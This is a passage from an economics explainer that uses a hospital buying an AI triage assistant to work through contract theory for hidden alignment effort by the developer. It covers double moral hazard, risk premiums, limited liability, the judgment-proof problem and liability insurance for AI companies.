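Suppose instead that the chances of 0.8 and 0.4 hold only if the hospital trains its nurses to use the assistant and keeps checking its ratings, at a cost of 30. Without this supervision, both chances fall by 0.3, to 0.5 and 0.1. Supervision is worth the 30 because it adds 0.3 × 200 = 60 to expected benefits. But once the hospital has sold the benefits, it receives the same price whether it supervises or not, so it skips supervision to save the 30. A developer who foresees this will pay only 0.5 × 200 = 100. The hospital then nets 100, compared with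 the 160 − 30 = 130 it could have netted with supervision.

Economists call this double moral hazard, because each side makes an effort that the contract cannot depend on. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo note that stronger incentives for the agent mean weaker incentives for the principal. If the developer's bonus is b, the hospital keeps 200 − b of the difference between good and bad benefits. The hospital supervises only if 0.3(200 − b) ≥ 30, which means b ≤ 100, and the developer makes a high effort only if b ≥ 90. With any bonus between 90 and 100, therefore, the developer makes a high effort, the hospital supervises, and the hospital nets the full 130.

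That range can easily disappear. If supervision costs 40, the hospital supervises only when the bonus is below about 67, but the developer still needs a bonus of 90. No split of the benefits motivates both, even though supervision would add 60, more than it costs. The hospital does best by motivating the developer and skipping supervision, which nets 100 instead of 120. So hidden effort can reduce the net benefit even when neither side minds risk.

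Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, study a version in which the principal first decides whether to supply a costly input, without which there is no output. The agent then acts, and may have options unknown to whoever judges the contract. They rank contracts by the average payoff each side can count on despite this uncertainty, and find that a fixed share of output plus a fixed fee does best. If the developer gets a quarter of the benefits and can count on an expected 1,000, the hospital can count on an expected payoff of at least 3,000 before its own costs and any fixed fee, whatever the developer does. The best contract gives the agent the largest share that still makes it worthwhile for the principal to supply the input. In the example with supervision at 30, this rule gives the developer half of the benefits, and a fixed fee then divides the gains.

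Carroll and Bolte also note that selling everything works again if the agent can walk away after seeing whether the principal has supplied its input. The developer could check that the nurses have been trained before it commits to the price. This helps with preparation but not with the hospital's monitoring, which happens after the sale.

This kind of sharing is common in franchising. The franchisee has to manage the local outlet well and the franchisor has to keep up the brand, so each keeps part of the revenue. *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts* (Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine, 1995) uses double moral hazard to explain why these contracts are often simple and linear, and seldom tailored to the individual franchisee or market. Carroll and Bolte object that the linear result depends on the model's assumption that the two efforts affect output only through a single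 combined measure, and that other kinds of contract would do equally well there. So a standard revenue share between an AI developer and its customers could be reasonable, but the model gives no strong reason to prefer it to a bonus.

Warranties may be a closer comparison for software. In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, Cooper and Ross (1985) analyse products whose performance depends on both the seller and the buyer. They explain that warranties cover only part of the loss because full cover would leave the buyer little reason to take care. In *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (1988), they ask why cover tends to shrink over time and end long before the product wears out. In their account, the best warranty balances the seller's incentive to build in quality against the buyer's incentive to be careful, and under certain conditions a two-period warranty achieves the first-best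 outcome. Similarly, a developer who compensated the hospital in full for every unfair triage rating would remove the hospital's financial reason to look for unfair ratings.

### Who knows the odds

In Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo's model, as in the textbook one, both sides have the same beliefs about how chance affects the result. But a developer that has tested its own system probably knows more than the hospital. Suppose the developer knows that high effort gives only a 0.7 chance of the good result, while the hospital still believes the chance is 0.8.

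If the hospital asks for a price of 160, the developer refuses, because high effort would leave it with an expected 240 − 160 − 36 = 44. If the hospital offers to pay 118 or 28 depending on the outcome, the developer signs and puts in low effort. High effort now adds only 0.3 × 90 = 27 to its expected pay, less than the 36 it costs, and low effort gives it 64. The hospital nets 116 and may never find out why. A hospital that misjudges the odds can therefore lose the deal if it sets a sale price, or get low effort if it offers a minimum bonus.

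Errors in the other direction cost less. If the hospital believes 0.7 and the truth is 0.8, it asks for 140, the developer makes a high effort, and the developer keeps 20 of the gains as rent. Laffont and Martimort treat this kind of private knowledge as a separate problem, adverse selection, which Proposition 2 does not address.

### Who makes the offer, and what that means for consumers

As with observable effort, the user's power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer affects the price much more than it affects the effort. If the hospital and the developer split the gain of 160 evenly, the price falls to 80 and the developer's pay becomes 220 or 20. The bonus is still 200, so the developer still chooses high effort and expects 144 after its costs.

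Even a developer with all the bargaining power would want to tie its pay to the benefits if its customers understood that a flat fee leads to low effort. Suppose a customer's only alternative is to go without, which is worth nothing. Expecting low effort, the customer would pay a flat fee of at most 180, all of which the developer would keep. If the developer instead took its pay out of the actual benefits, it could collect an average of 260 and keep 224 after the cost of high effort. But a customer who took high effort for granted would pay a flat fee of up to 260. The developer could then make a low effort and keep all 260, so it would have no reason to offer anything else.

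An ordinary consumer who subscribes to an AI system on standard terms is closer to that last case. The developer writes the terms, but this alone would only raise the price. More seriously, the consumer rarely knows how alignment effort changes the odds of a good result. The benefits, perhaps better advice or time saved, are hard to prove to anyone else. They also depend heavily on how the consumer uses the system and whether the consumer checks its answers. Because the subscription fee is flat, the developer would choose low effort in a single transaction.

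However, subscriptions continue from month to month, and consumers can cancel. Sappington (1991), in *Incentives in Principal-Agent Relationships*, treats repeated relationships separately from one-off contracts, and Yoo and Giannetti's model covers only one-off contracts. The minimum-bonus formula still gives a rough idea of how much revenue the developer would have to lose through cancellations to induce effort. If the amounts in the example are in thousands of dollars, a bad result has to cost the developer at least $90,000 more in lost revenue than a good one. The loss would just reach that amount if 9,000 subscribers all had the same bad experience and each withdrew $10 of future payments. But they would have to notice the bad result first, and a subscriber is unlikely to cancel over unfair treatment of somebody else.

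## Hidden effort and a developer who dislikes risk

When effort is observable, a fixed fee lets the hospital specify the alignment level and also shields the developer from risk. Yoo and Giannetti note that these two aims conflict once effort is hidden, because pay then has to vary with benefits that partly depend on chance. But they prove only the risk-neutral case, in which the conflict costs nothing. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, and Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, analysed the case of a developer who dislikes risk in detail, and it also appears in the textbook that Yoo and Giannetti adapted.

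The risk-averse developer would refuse the minimum-bonus contract for the risk-neutral developer, so the hospital now has to pay more. That contract pays 118 after the good result and 28 after the bad one. To the risk-averse developer it is worth 0.8√118 + 0.2√28 − 2, or about 7.75, which is less than the 8 the developer gets by refusing.

### The cheapest contract for high effort

Suppose the hospital wants high effort. It looks for the pay w(π) that minimises expected pay,

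∫ w(π) f(π|e1) dπ,

subject to the participation constraint, with multiplier γ,

∫ v(w(π)) f(π|e1) dπ − g(e1) ≥ ū,

and the incentive constraint, with multiplier μ,

∫ v(w(π)) [f(π|e1) − f(π|e2)] dπ ≥ g(e1) − g(e2).

Differentiating with respect to the pay at a single value of π gives

−f(π|e1) + γ v′(w(π)) f(π|e1) + μ v′(w(π)) [f(π|e1) − f(π|e2)] = 0.

The first two terms are the same as when effort is observable. The third is the effect on incentives. A little more pay after a given result encourages high effort if high effort makes that result more likely, and discourages it otherwise. Dividing by v′(w(π)) f(π|e1) and rearranging gives the rule for the second-best contract:

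1/v′(w(π)) = γ + μ[1 − f(π|e2)/f(π|e1)].

Any contract that satisfies this rule and both constraints is the cheapest there is, not just cheaper than similar contracts. This follows because the problem is convex, which Grossman and Hart show is true when the utility of pay is separate from the burden of effort, as it is here. Holmstrom's MIT slides show how to make the problem convex by having the hospital choose the utility that the developer gets from pay after each result, instead of the pay itself. Both constraints are then linear in the hospital's choices, and each extra unit of utility costs more to provide than the last.

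With only two possible results, the constraints alone are enough to find the contract. Let uH and uL be the utility of the developer's pay after the good and the bad result. High effort costs 2 and adds 0.4 to the chance of getting uH, so the incentive constraint requires 0.4(uH − uL) = 2, or

uH − uL = 5.

The participation constraint requires

0.8uH + 0.2uL = 8 + 2 = 10.

The solution is uH = 11 and uL = 6, so the hospital pays 121 or 36. Expected pay is 0.8 × 121 + 0.2 × 36 = 104, and the hospital nets 260 − 104 = 156. With observable effort it paid 100 and netted 160, so the risk premium is 4.

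The developer's utility is 8 in both cases, so the hospital bears the whole loss. Goldstein uses Jensen's inequality to show that hidden effort always raises the expected pay needed for high effort. The inequality implies that a risk-averse developer values uncertain pay at less than its average.

A larger bonus would also lead to high effort, but it would cost the hospital more. The contract from the renegotiation example, which pays 144 or 4, also gives the developer an average utility of 10, but its expected pay is 116. The hospital should therefore offer a risk-averse developer just enough incentive to choose high effort.

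### How the rule sets pay

The left-hand side of the rule, 1/v′(w), is again the cost of one more unit of utility. It rises with pay, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay. In the example 1/v′(w) = 2√w, which is 22 after the good result and 12 after the bad one. The likelihood ratios are 0.5 and 3, so the rule requires

22 = γ + 0.5μ and 12 = γ − 2μ,

which gives γ = 20 and μ = 4.

The term γ is the same after every result and sets the general level of pay. Its value of 20 is the rate at which expected pay would rise if the developer's reservation utility went up slightly. The bracket, one minus the likelihood ratio, is positive for results that are more likely under high effort and negative for results that are more likely under low effort. The multiplier μ determines how strongly pay responds to that evidence. Its value of 4 is the rate at which expected pay would rise if cutting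 corners became slightly easier for the developer while high effort stayed just as hard.

μ must be positive. If it were zero, the right-hand side would be constant and the contract would be a flat fee, under which the developer chooses low effort. If it were negative, pay would be higher after results that are evidence of low effort, which would make low effort even more attractive. Holmstrom proves the same for continuous effort, where a positive μ means that the user would still like slightly more effort than the best contract induces. In the two-effort model, γ must also be positive. The likelihood ratio is above one for some results, since both densities integrate to one, and if γ were zero the right-hand side would be negative for those results.

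Under this rule, the size of the benefits affects the developer's pay only through the likelihood ratio. If the hospital's benefits doubled to 600 and 200, with the same probabilities, the cheapest contract for high effort would still pay 121 or 36. Holmstrom makes this point in his slides by replacing the principal's payoff with some other function of the outcome, which leaves the contract unchanged. By contrast, selling the benefits to the developer makes the developer's bonus as large as the benefits at stake.

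Insurance deductibles follow the same logic. In Holmstrom's example, precautions affect the chance of an accident but not the amount of damage. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest, because only the accident itself is evidence about the precautions. Similarly, suppose the developer's effort affects only whether the triage assistant causes a serious incident, after which the hospital's benefits fall at random to either 150 or 50. Both results have the same likelihood ratio, so the developer should receive the same pay after either.

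A principal who knows the agent's preferences can predict what the agent will do without observing it, as Hart and Holmstrom (1986) note in *The Theory of Contracts*. Here, the hospital knows that the developer will choose high effort because it designed the contract to have that effect. Holmstrom (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, finds it surprising that the best contract still looks as if the principal were making statistical inferences. One time in five, the developer works hard, has bad luck and receives 36 instead of 121, although nobody doubts that it worked hard.

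The model assumes that the hospital keeps to the contract, and the incentive depends on this. Once the work is finished, the developer would prefer a flat 102 to its uncertain pay, which it values the same as a certain 100. The hospital would save 2 on average, so both sides would want the swap. But a developer who expected that offer would skip the effort and collect the 102 anyway.

### How large the premium is

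For a developer with v(w) = √w, the premium has a simple formula. Let u be the utility of pay and L the likelihood ratio, both of which vary with the result. Pay is u², so expected pay under high effort is

E[u²] = (E[u])² + Var(u).

The participation constraint fixes E[u] at ū + g(e1). The fixed fee in the observable case is the square of this value, so the premium is Var(u).

Since 1/v′(w) = 2u, the rule for the contract becomes

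u = γ/2 + (μ/2)(1 − L).

The average of L under high effort is always 1, because weighting f(π|e2)/f(π|e1) by f(π|e1) leaves f(π|e2), which integrates to one. Hence

Var(u) = (μ/2)² Var(L).

The incentive constraint can be written as E[u(1 − L)] = g(e1) − g(e2). Substituting for u turns its left-hand side into (μ/2)Var(L), so μ/2 = [g(e1) − g(e2)]/Var(L), and

risk premium = [g(e1) − g(e2)]² / Var(L).

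In the example, Var(L) = 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.2 × (3 − 1)² = 1, so the premium is 2²/1 = 4. The formula holds as long as the resulting contract never requires a negative u, since u is a square root.

The premium is proportional to the square of the effort cost, so doubling the cost quadruples the premium. The variance of L measures how much the results reveal about effort. If every result had a likelihood ratio close to one, the variance would be close to zero and the premium would be very large.

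When there are two possible results, with p1 and p2 as the chances of the good one under high and low effort, the variance is

Var(L) = (p1 − p2)² / [p1(1 − p1)].

The risk-neutral developer's minimum bonus depended only on the difference between p1 and p2. The premium also depends on how often a diligent developer fails. If high effort raises the chance of a good result from 0.5 to 0.9, the premium is 2.25. If it raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.5, the premium is 6.25, even though the difference is still 0.4. Bad results are stronger evidence of low effort when diligent developers rarely get them. So the premium should be smaller for a mature product that works reliably when its developer is careful than for an experimental one that often gives bad results even then.

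Errors in measuring the benefits now cost the hospital money too. If it records a quarter of good results as bad, as in the earlier example, Var(L) falls from 1 to 0.375 and the premium rises from 4 to about 10.7.

In some versions of the model, the premium almost vanishes. Holmstrom's slides describe an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which results follow a normal distribution, so extremely bad results are extremely strong evidence of slacking. The principal can pay a nearly flat wage and threaten a huge punishment for results so bad that a hard-working agent would almost never produce them. As the punishments get harsher and rarer, the outcome gets arbitrarily close to the first-best without reaching it. The scheme needs punishments of unlimited severity, so it isn't much use to a hospital dealing with a real company.

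### When the hospital settles for low effort

Hidden effort makes high alignment more expensive but doesn't change the price of low alignment, since a flat fee of 64 still buys low effort. In the running example, the hospital's choice stays the same because it still nets 156 from high effort, well above the 116 it nets from low effort.

Suppose the signal is weaker because low effort brings the good result with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4, and everything else stays the same. The developer needs a gap of 2/0.2 = 10 units of utility between the two results, so it must receive 12 units for the good result and 2 for the bad one, which means pay of 144 or 4. The variance of the likelihood ratio falls to 0.25, the premium rises to 4/0.25 = 16, and expected pay rises to 116. Low effort also becomes more attractive to the hospital because it now brings expected benefits of 220.

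| What the hospital nets | Low effort succeeds with probability 0.4 | Low effort succeeds with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| High effort, observable | 160 | 160 |
| High effort, hidden | 156 | 144 |
| Low effort, observable or hidden | 116 | 156 |

With the weaker signal, the hospital would buy high effort if it could observe effort, because high effort would yield 160 and low effort 156. When effort is hidden, high effort would yield only 144, so the hospital buys low effort. Goldstein mentions this switch as a possibility in the textbook model.

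The hospital avoids the premium of 16 by giving up on high effort, so it loses only 4. In general, hidden effort costs the user the smaller of two amounts: the premium, or the advantage that high effort had when it was observable. The fall in alignment can matter much more to patients than the hospital's loss suggests.

The switch happens over a fairly narrow range of probabilities. If high effort brings the good result with probability 0.8, the hospital buys observable high effort when it raises the probability by more than 0.18 compared with low effort, but hidden high effort has to raise it by about 0.24 to be worth buying. The range of effort costs is similarly narrow. With the original probabilities, the hospital would pay for observable high effort up to a cost of 4 units of utility, but for hidden high effort only up to about 3.5.

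According to Hart and Holmstrom, the theory's main economic content comes from distortions of this kind, more than from the exact shape of the pay scheme. They write that a principal could often get the agent to behave as if nothing were hidden, but that doing so is rarely worth the cost.

With only two effort levels, alignment either stays high or falls to its low level. If effort can vary continuously, hidden effort may lower alignment only partway. In an example from Holmstrom's 1979 paper, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. For a fixed weight on the repairman's welfare, the best average running time is 1 when effort is observable and 1/2 when it is hidden. The weighted sum of the two sides' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

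### When better results earn less

In Stole's three-result example, the middling result was weaker evidence of high effort than the poor one, even though high effort dominated low effort. Because pay depends on how strongly a result indicates high effort, dominance does not guarantee that pay rises with benefits either. The developer in the following example has the same preferences as before.

| | Poor result | Middling result | Good result |
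|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under high effort | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability under low effort | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of this result or better, high effort | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of this result or better, low effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio (low effort ÷ high effort) | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Pay in the cheapest contract for high effort | 25 | 149 | 114 |

High effort dominates low effort, but the developer earns most after the middling result because that result is the stronger evidence of high effort. Careful work turns many poor results into middling ones, while a good result depends mostly on luck. A middling result is therefore three times as likely under high effort as under low effort, and a good result is only 1.25 times as likely.

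Pay rises with benefits if the likelihood ratio

f(π|e2)/f(π|e1)

falls as π rises. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It is a stronger condition than dominance. If the ratio falls steadily, low effort is more likely than high effort to produce each result up to some point, and less likely to produce each result beyond it, and dominance follows from that. The table shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

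The property can fail even when benefits are just effort plus luck. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture gives the example of a distribution with two humps. Suppose that luck usually brings either a small boost or a large one, and that the gap between them is larger than the effect of effort. Benefits somewhat above what high effort and a small boost would bring then probably come from low effort and a large boost. With more than two possible effort levels, the usual proof that pay rises with results needs a further condition. In *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, Rogerson adds convexity of the distribution function, which roughly means diminishing returns to effort, and proves that pay never falls as output rises if both this condition and the property hold.

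A contract that pays less for better results could tempt the developer to make results worse. In the example, a developer who saw the hospital heading for a good result could earn 35 more by making the assistant slightly worse. The hospital can remove that temptation by paying the same amount, about 128, after middling and good results, and 22 after a poor one. This raises expected pay only from 106.6 to 107.1. A sensible hospital would accept the extra cost, particularly as it can only guess at the probabilities.

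### Which developers are risk-averse

Whether the premium matters in practice depends on how much the developer dislikes a gamble of this size. Goldstein's diversification argument suggests that a large AI company with diversified shareholders is close to risk-neutral. The risk-neutral result is a good approximation for such a company, so a hospital could get high effort for very little more than it would pay if it could observe the effort.

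Adding wealth to the running example shows how much a developer's size matters. Suppose the developer has other wealth W, so that v(w) = √(W + w). As before, refusing is worth a certain 64, and a fixed fee of 100 just compensates for high effort. High effort then lowers the developer's utility by √(W + 100) − √(W + 64), which shrinks as W grows. The premium is the square of this loss divided by Var(L).

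| Other wealth | Premium, original signal | Premium, weaker signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 900 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

If the amounts are in thousands of dollars, reserves of $900,000 are enough to cut the premium from $4,000 to about $330. With the weaker signal, the hospital would buy low alignment from a start-up with no reserves but high alignment from a developer with $900,000, because that developer's premium would be $1,300 and high effort is worth $4,000 to the hospital. So when effort is hidden, larger developers have an advantage unrelated to how good they are at alignment.

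The premium also depends on how risk-averse the developer is. With v(w) = ln w and no other wealth, the developer's relative risk aversion, the standard measure, is twice as high as with √w. If a fixed fee of 100 still just compensates the developer for high effort, the cheapest contract under the original signal pays 125 or about 41. Expected pay is 108.2, so the premium roughly doubles.

Having many customers reduces a developer's risk only if their results are fairly independent. Consider a company with 100 hospital contracts, each paying 121 or 36. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of its total revenue is about 3% of the average. But the hospitals all use the same software, so a fault could affect them all at once. If all 100 results were good or bad together, the standard deviation would be about 33% of the average, the same as for a company with a single contract.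 An AI vendor probably falls between these two cases, since the shared model causes some bad results and conditions at individual hospitals cause others.

The people who do the work at a risk-neutral company may not be risk-neutral themselves. If managers can see and document whether the engineers ran the gender-swap tests and acted on the results, the company can pay them fixed salaries and absorb the variation in its own revenue. If managers can't tell, the company faces the same problem with its engineers that the hospital faces with the company. It then has to pay them a risk premium for hidden effort, which adds to the cost of high alignment and so to the price the hospital pays. When the vendor is large, the cost of hidden effort therefore depends more on how well it can supervise its engineers than on its shareholders.

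## Hidden effort and a developer who cannot pay

Several of the contracts that worked for a risk-neutral developer required it to pay the hospital after a bad result. Now suppose the developer has no money, so limited liability keeps its pay from falling below zero. It is still risk-neutral, but the value it gets from refusing the contract, ū, is now 0 instead of 64.

### Why the floor costs the hospital money

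The bonus still has to be at least 90 to make high effort worthwhile. Without the floor, the hospital could pay 54 after the good result and −36 after the bad one. Average pay would be 0.8 × 54 − 0.2 × 36 = 36, which just covers the cost of effort. The hospital would net 260 − 36 = 224, the same as if it could observe the effort.

The floor rules out paying −36 after the bad result, so the least the hospital can pay then is 0. To get high effort, it still has to pay 90 more after the good result, so the cheapest contract pays 90 after the good result and 0 after the bad one. Expected pay is 0.8 × 90 = 72, twice what the effort costs. The developer keeps a rent of 36, and the hospital nets 188.

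Selling the benefits to the developer works even less well. The benefits may be only 100, so the developer can't be sure of paying more than that.

| Contract | Pay after 300 | Pay after 100 | Developer's rent | Hospital nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, no floor | 54 | −36 | 0 | 224 |
| High effort, floor at zero | 90 | 0 | 36 | 188 |
| Sale for 100 | 200 | 0 | 124 | 100 |
| Low effort, no pay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

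The sale still leads to high effort, but the hospital would do better to pay nothing and accept low effort.

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for an engineering problem in which the agent secretly chooses one of two controllers for a noisy system. The agent in the paper is risk-averse. With a risk-neutral agent and no discounting, the paper's formulas give exactly 54 and −36 without a floor, and 90 and 0 with one. With the floor, only the incentive constraint holds with equality, because the developer would have accepted the contract for less.

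In *Limited Liability Contracts* (1983), Sappington made the general point that a limit on penalties changes the principal's best contract even when the agent is risk-neutral. The rent is a transfer, so the two sides together still gain 224 with high effort. But the hospital counts the rent as a cost when it decides whether high effort is worth paying for.

### How large the rent is

Let b be the minimum bonus, and suppose low effort costs nothing. A developer who makes a low effort still gets the bonus with probability p2, so signing the contract is worth at least p2·b to it. High effort has to be worth at least as much. The rent is therefore

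p2·b = g(e1) × p2/(p1 − p2).

In the example, the rent is 0.4 × 90 = 36, which is what the developer could collect through luck alone. If L = p2/p1 is the likelihood ratio of the good result, the rent equals g(e1) × L/(1 − L), so it grows without limit as the good result becomes weaker evidence of effort.

Better alternatives for the developer reduce the rent, and so does money of its own that it can lose. If A is the most that the hospital can take from it, then

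rent = p2·b − ū − A, or zero if that is negative.

The floor did not matter in the base example because the developer needed ū = 64, more than the 36 it could expect to get by luck. The floor can still matter at ū = 64 if the signal is weak enough. For example, if low effort succeeds with probability 0.6, the minimum bonus is 180 and p2·b is 108, which leaves the developer a rent of 108 − 64 = 44.

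The formula also suggests a remedy, which is a deposit that the developer forfeits after a bad result. When ū = 0, a developer who can put down 36 gets no rent. One who can put down only 20 receives 70 after a good result, loses the 20 after a bad one, and still gets a rent of 16.

### When the hospital settles for less

With ū = 0 and the weaker signal, the rent is 108. High effort brings expected benefits of 260 and requires expected pay of 0.8 × 180 = 144, so the hospital nets 116. Low effort brings 220 and requires no pay, so the hospital buys low alignment. If it could observe effort, high effort would net it 224.

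The floor causes this switch over a much wider range than risk aversion did. If high effort succeeds with probability 0.8, it is now worth buying only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 0.38, compared with about 0.24 for the risk-averse developer and 0.18 when effort is observable. With the original probabilities, the highest cost at which high effort is worth buying falls from 80 to 40, because the hospital has to pay twice the cost on average.

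The two sides' combined loss has a limit. In *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa study the ratio of total welfare under the best effort to total welfare under the effort the principal pays for. They assume limited liability and that better results are always stronger evidence of effort. In the worst case, this ratio equals the number of effort levels, so with only two levels, high and low, the two sides keep at least about half of the possible gains.

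The loss in the example is tiny, 220 instead of 224, but it can come close to the limit. Suppose a good result is worth 1,000 and a bad one nothing, and high effort costs 410 and raises the chance of success from 5% to 50%. After the cost of effort, high effort yields 90 in total and low effort yields 50. To get high effort, the hospital would have to offer a bonus of about 911, which would leave it with 44, less than the 50 it keeps under low effort. It therefore chooses low effort, and the two sides lose 40 of the possible 90.

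### Paying for the strongest evidence

If there are more than two possible results, the hospital can cut the rent by paying only after the results that best indicate high effort. Suppose benefits follow a bell curve with the same averages as before, 260 under high effort and 180 under low effort, and a standard deviation of 80.

| Bonus paid if benefits exceed | Chance under high effort | Chance under low effort | Minimum bonus | Rent |
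|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 50% | 15.9% | 105 | 16.7 |
| 340 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 265 | 6.0 |
| 420 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 1,682 | 2.3 |

As the target rises, a lazy developer becomes less likely to reach it by luck, and the rent shrinks towards zero. But the hospital would have to pay 1,682 for benefits of little more than 420. Such a large bonus would also give both sides a very strong reason to misreport the benefits.

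Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, considered contracts that avoid this, in which pay cannot exceed the benefits and the principal's share never falls when the benefits rise. Under standard assumptions about the signal, the best such contract is a debt, in which the principal receives the benefits up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest. Effort still falls short of the first-best. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) shows that the best contract is either a debt or a capped bonus, depending on whether the returns to giving the agent incentives rise or fall as luck improves.

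The contract that pays the developer 90 after a good result and 0 after a bad one is equivalent to a debt of 210 owed to the hospital. A good result is worth 300, so the hospital takes 210 and the developer keeps 90. A bad result is worth only 100, so the hospital takes all of it.

### Rare, severe penalties

Large rewards for exceptionally good results are limited by what the hospital can pay. Mirrlees's scheme instead uses large penalties for exceptionally bad results, which are limited by what the developer can pay. This example uses the same bell curves and the risk-averse developer, who needs an average utility of 10 from its pay. The hospital pays a flat fee and imposes a penalty if benefits fall below a cutoff. The example assumes for now that the hospital can make the penalty as painful as it likes.

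| Penalty if benefits fall below | Chance under high effort | Chance under low effort | Penalty needed, in units of utility | Flat fee needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15 | 106.8 |
| 20 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 93 | 102.5 |
| −60 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 1,517 | 101.0 |

A negative benefit means the assistant did more harm than good. Low effort makes a result below 100 about 7 times as likely, and a result below −60 about 43 times as likely. As the cutoff for the penalty falls, the penalty must grow, but the chance that a diligent developer suffers it shrinks faster, so the fee approaches 100, which is what effort costs when it can be observed.

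If the developer's pay cannot fall below zero, the hospital cannot impose any of the penalties in this table. It can at most withhold the whole fee, which is worth just over 10 units of utility to the developer, and the smallest penalty in the table is 15. The hospital has to use smaller penalties for more common results, so it penalizes diligent developers more often.

The scheme has a second weakness that would remain even if the developer were rich. It depends on knowing how likely extremely bad results are at each level of effort, and nobody can estimate a 0.003% chance from a few years of hospital data. If a shared data fault can ruin the results whatever the developer does, a terrible result is very weak evidence of low effort.

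### Harms larger than the developer's assets

The law uses penalties of this kind when it makes people pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when they can't pay in full. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way.

Suppose a fault in the triage assistant could cause a loss of 10,000, and an effort costing 36 cuts the chance of it from 2% to 1%. The effort saves 100 in expected losses, so it is well worth making. But a developer with assets of y can lose only y, so the effort saves it just 0.01 × y. It makes the effort only if

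0.01 × y ≥ 36, or y ≥ 3,600.

If the amounts are in thousands of dollars, a developer with less than $3.6 million to lose will skip a $36,000 precaution against a $10 million harm. A liability cap in the contract has the same effect on a rich developer. With a cap of $100,000, the precaution saves the developer only $1,000 on average.

That calculation assumes strict liability, which makes the developer pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take proper care. High effort then removes the whole 2% chance of losing its assets, so 1,800 is enough. Shavell finds that negligence has this advantage in general, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, also notes that the two rules create different incentives when the injurer can't pay in full. However, to apply a negligence rule, a court must establish how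 careful the developer was, which is difficult when effort is hidden.

The threshold also depends slightly on whether care takes time or money. In Shavell's model, care is effort that leaves the developer's assets intact. If the 36 is cash instead, the threshold falls from 3,600 to 3,564, because after a disaster that cash would have gone to the victims anyway. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, observes that this effect is less important when the probability of harm is low.

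Developers with few assets are also too willing to sell risky products. A developer with assets of 1,000 that makes little effort expects to pay 20 in damages, although the expected harm is 200. It will therefore sell the assistant if its profit before damages is above 20. A negligence rule doesn't correct this for careful developers, since they pay nothing for the harm that remains despite their care.

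### Making the developer buy insurance

Liability insurance would let victims collect the full 10,000, but a risk-neutral developer with few assets won't buy it voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. For the developer with 1,000, full cover would cost at least 100, even if it made high effort and the insurer charged only the expected payout, while going without cover costs it 20.

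The effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe the developer's effort. If it can, it charges 100 after high effort and 200 after low effort, so the developer spends 36 on high effort to save 100. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the insurance covers all the developer's losses, so the developer makes a low effort and the premium settles at 200. This can be worse than having no insurance. An uninsured developer with 5,000 would spend 36 on high effort to save 50, but would stop doing so once it had full cover.

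An alternative is to let only developers with enough assets sell the product. In the example, requiring assets of 3,600 would ensure high effort, but it would also exclude a developer with assets of 1,000 whose assistant was worth far more to hospitals than the expected harm. Shavell finds that, because of such exclusions, the best requirement is always smaller than the possible harm. He concludes that compulsory insurance does better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe care, and may do worse if they can't.

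Shavell's earlier paper considers other remedies. The law can extend liability to a richer company that can control the developer, such as its parent. Regulators can require particular precautions if they know which ones work. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose.

### When insurers reduce risk and when they add to it

An insurer with many clients may be able to learn things about a developer that a single hospital can't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how often insurers use such knowledge to reduce harm, and applies the findings to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

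On this account, insurance reduces hidden risk-taking when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. Insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they sell large catastrophe policies to large commercial clients, because waiting to learn from claims would be ruinous. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. Specialised insurers and mutuals, which their policyholders own, have the best records. A dominant insurer can also keep more of the gains from safety research than one whose competitors copy the results.

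Insurance tends to make things worse when insurers cannot monitor their clients cheaply, when they underprice cover to win customers, or when claims arrive decades after the careless act. It can also do harm when reducing liability is cheaper than reducing the harm itself. Trout cites Schwarcz and Wolff's finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information. Evidence from pollution insurance fits the general pattern, since cover for small, frequent pollution has had weak or even harmful effects, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced risk.

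Trout expected inability to pay to be the main problem at frontier AI companies, but concluded that it wasn't. Trout tested this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were doubtful cases that might have been able to raise the money. Those two look less doubtful now. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, cited a Bloomberg report that it was seeking new money at nearly five times that figure. However, a high valuation is not cash, and it could collapse after the kind of disaster that causes the claim.

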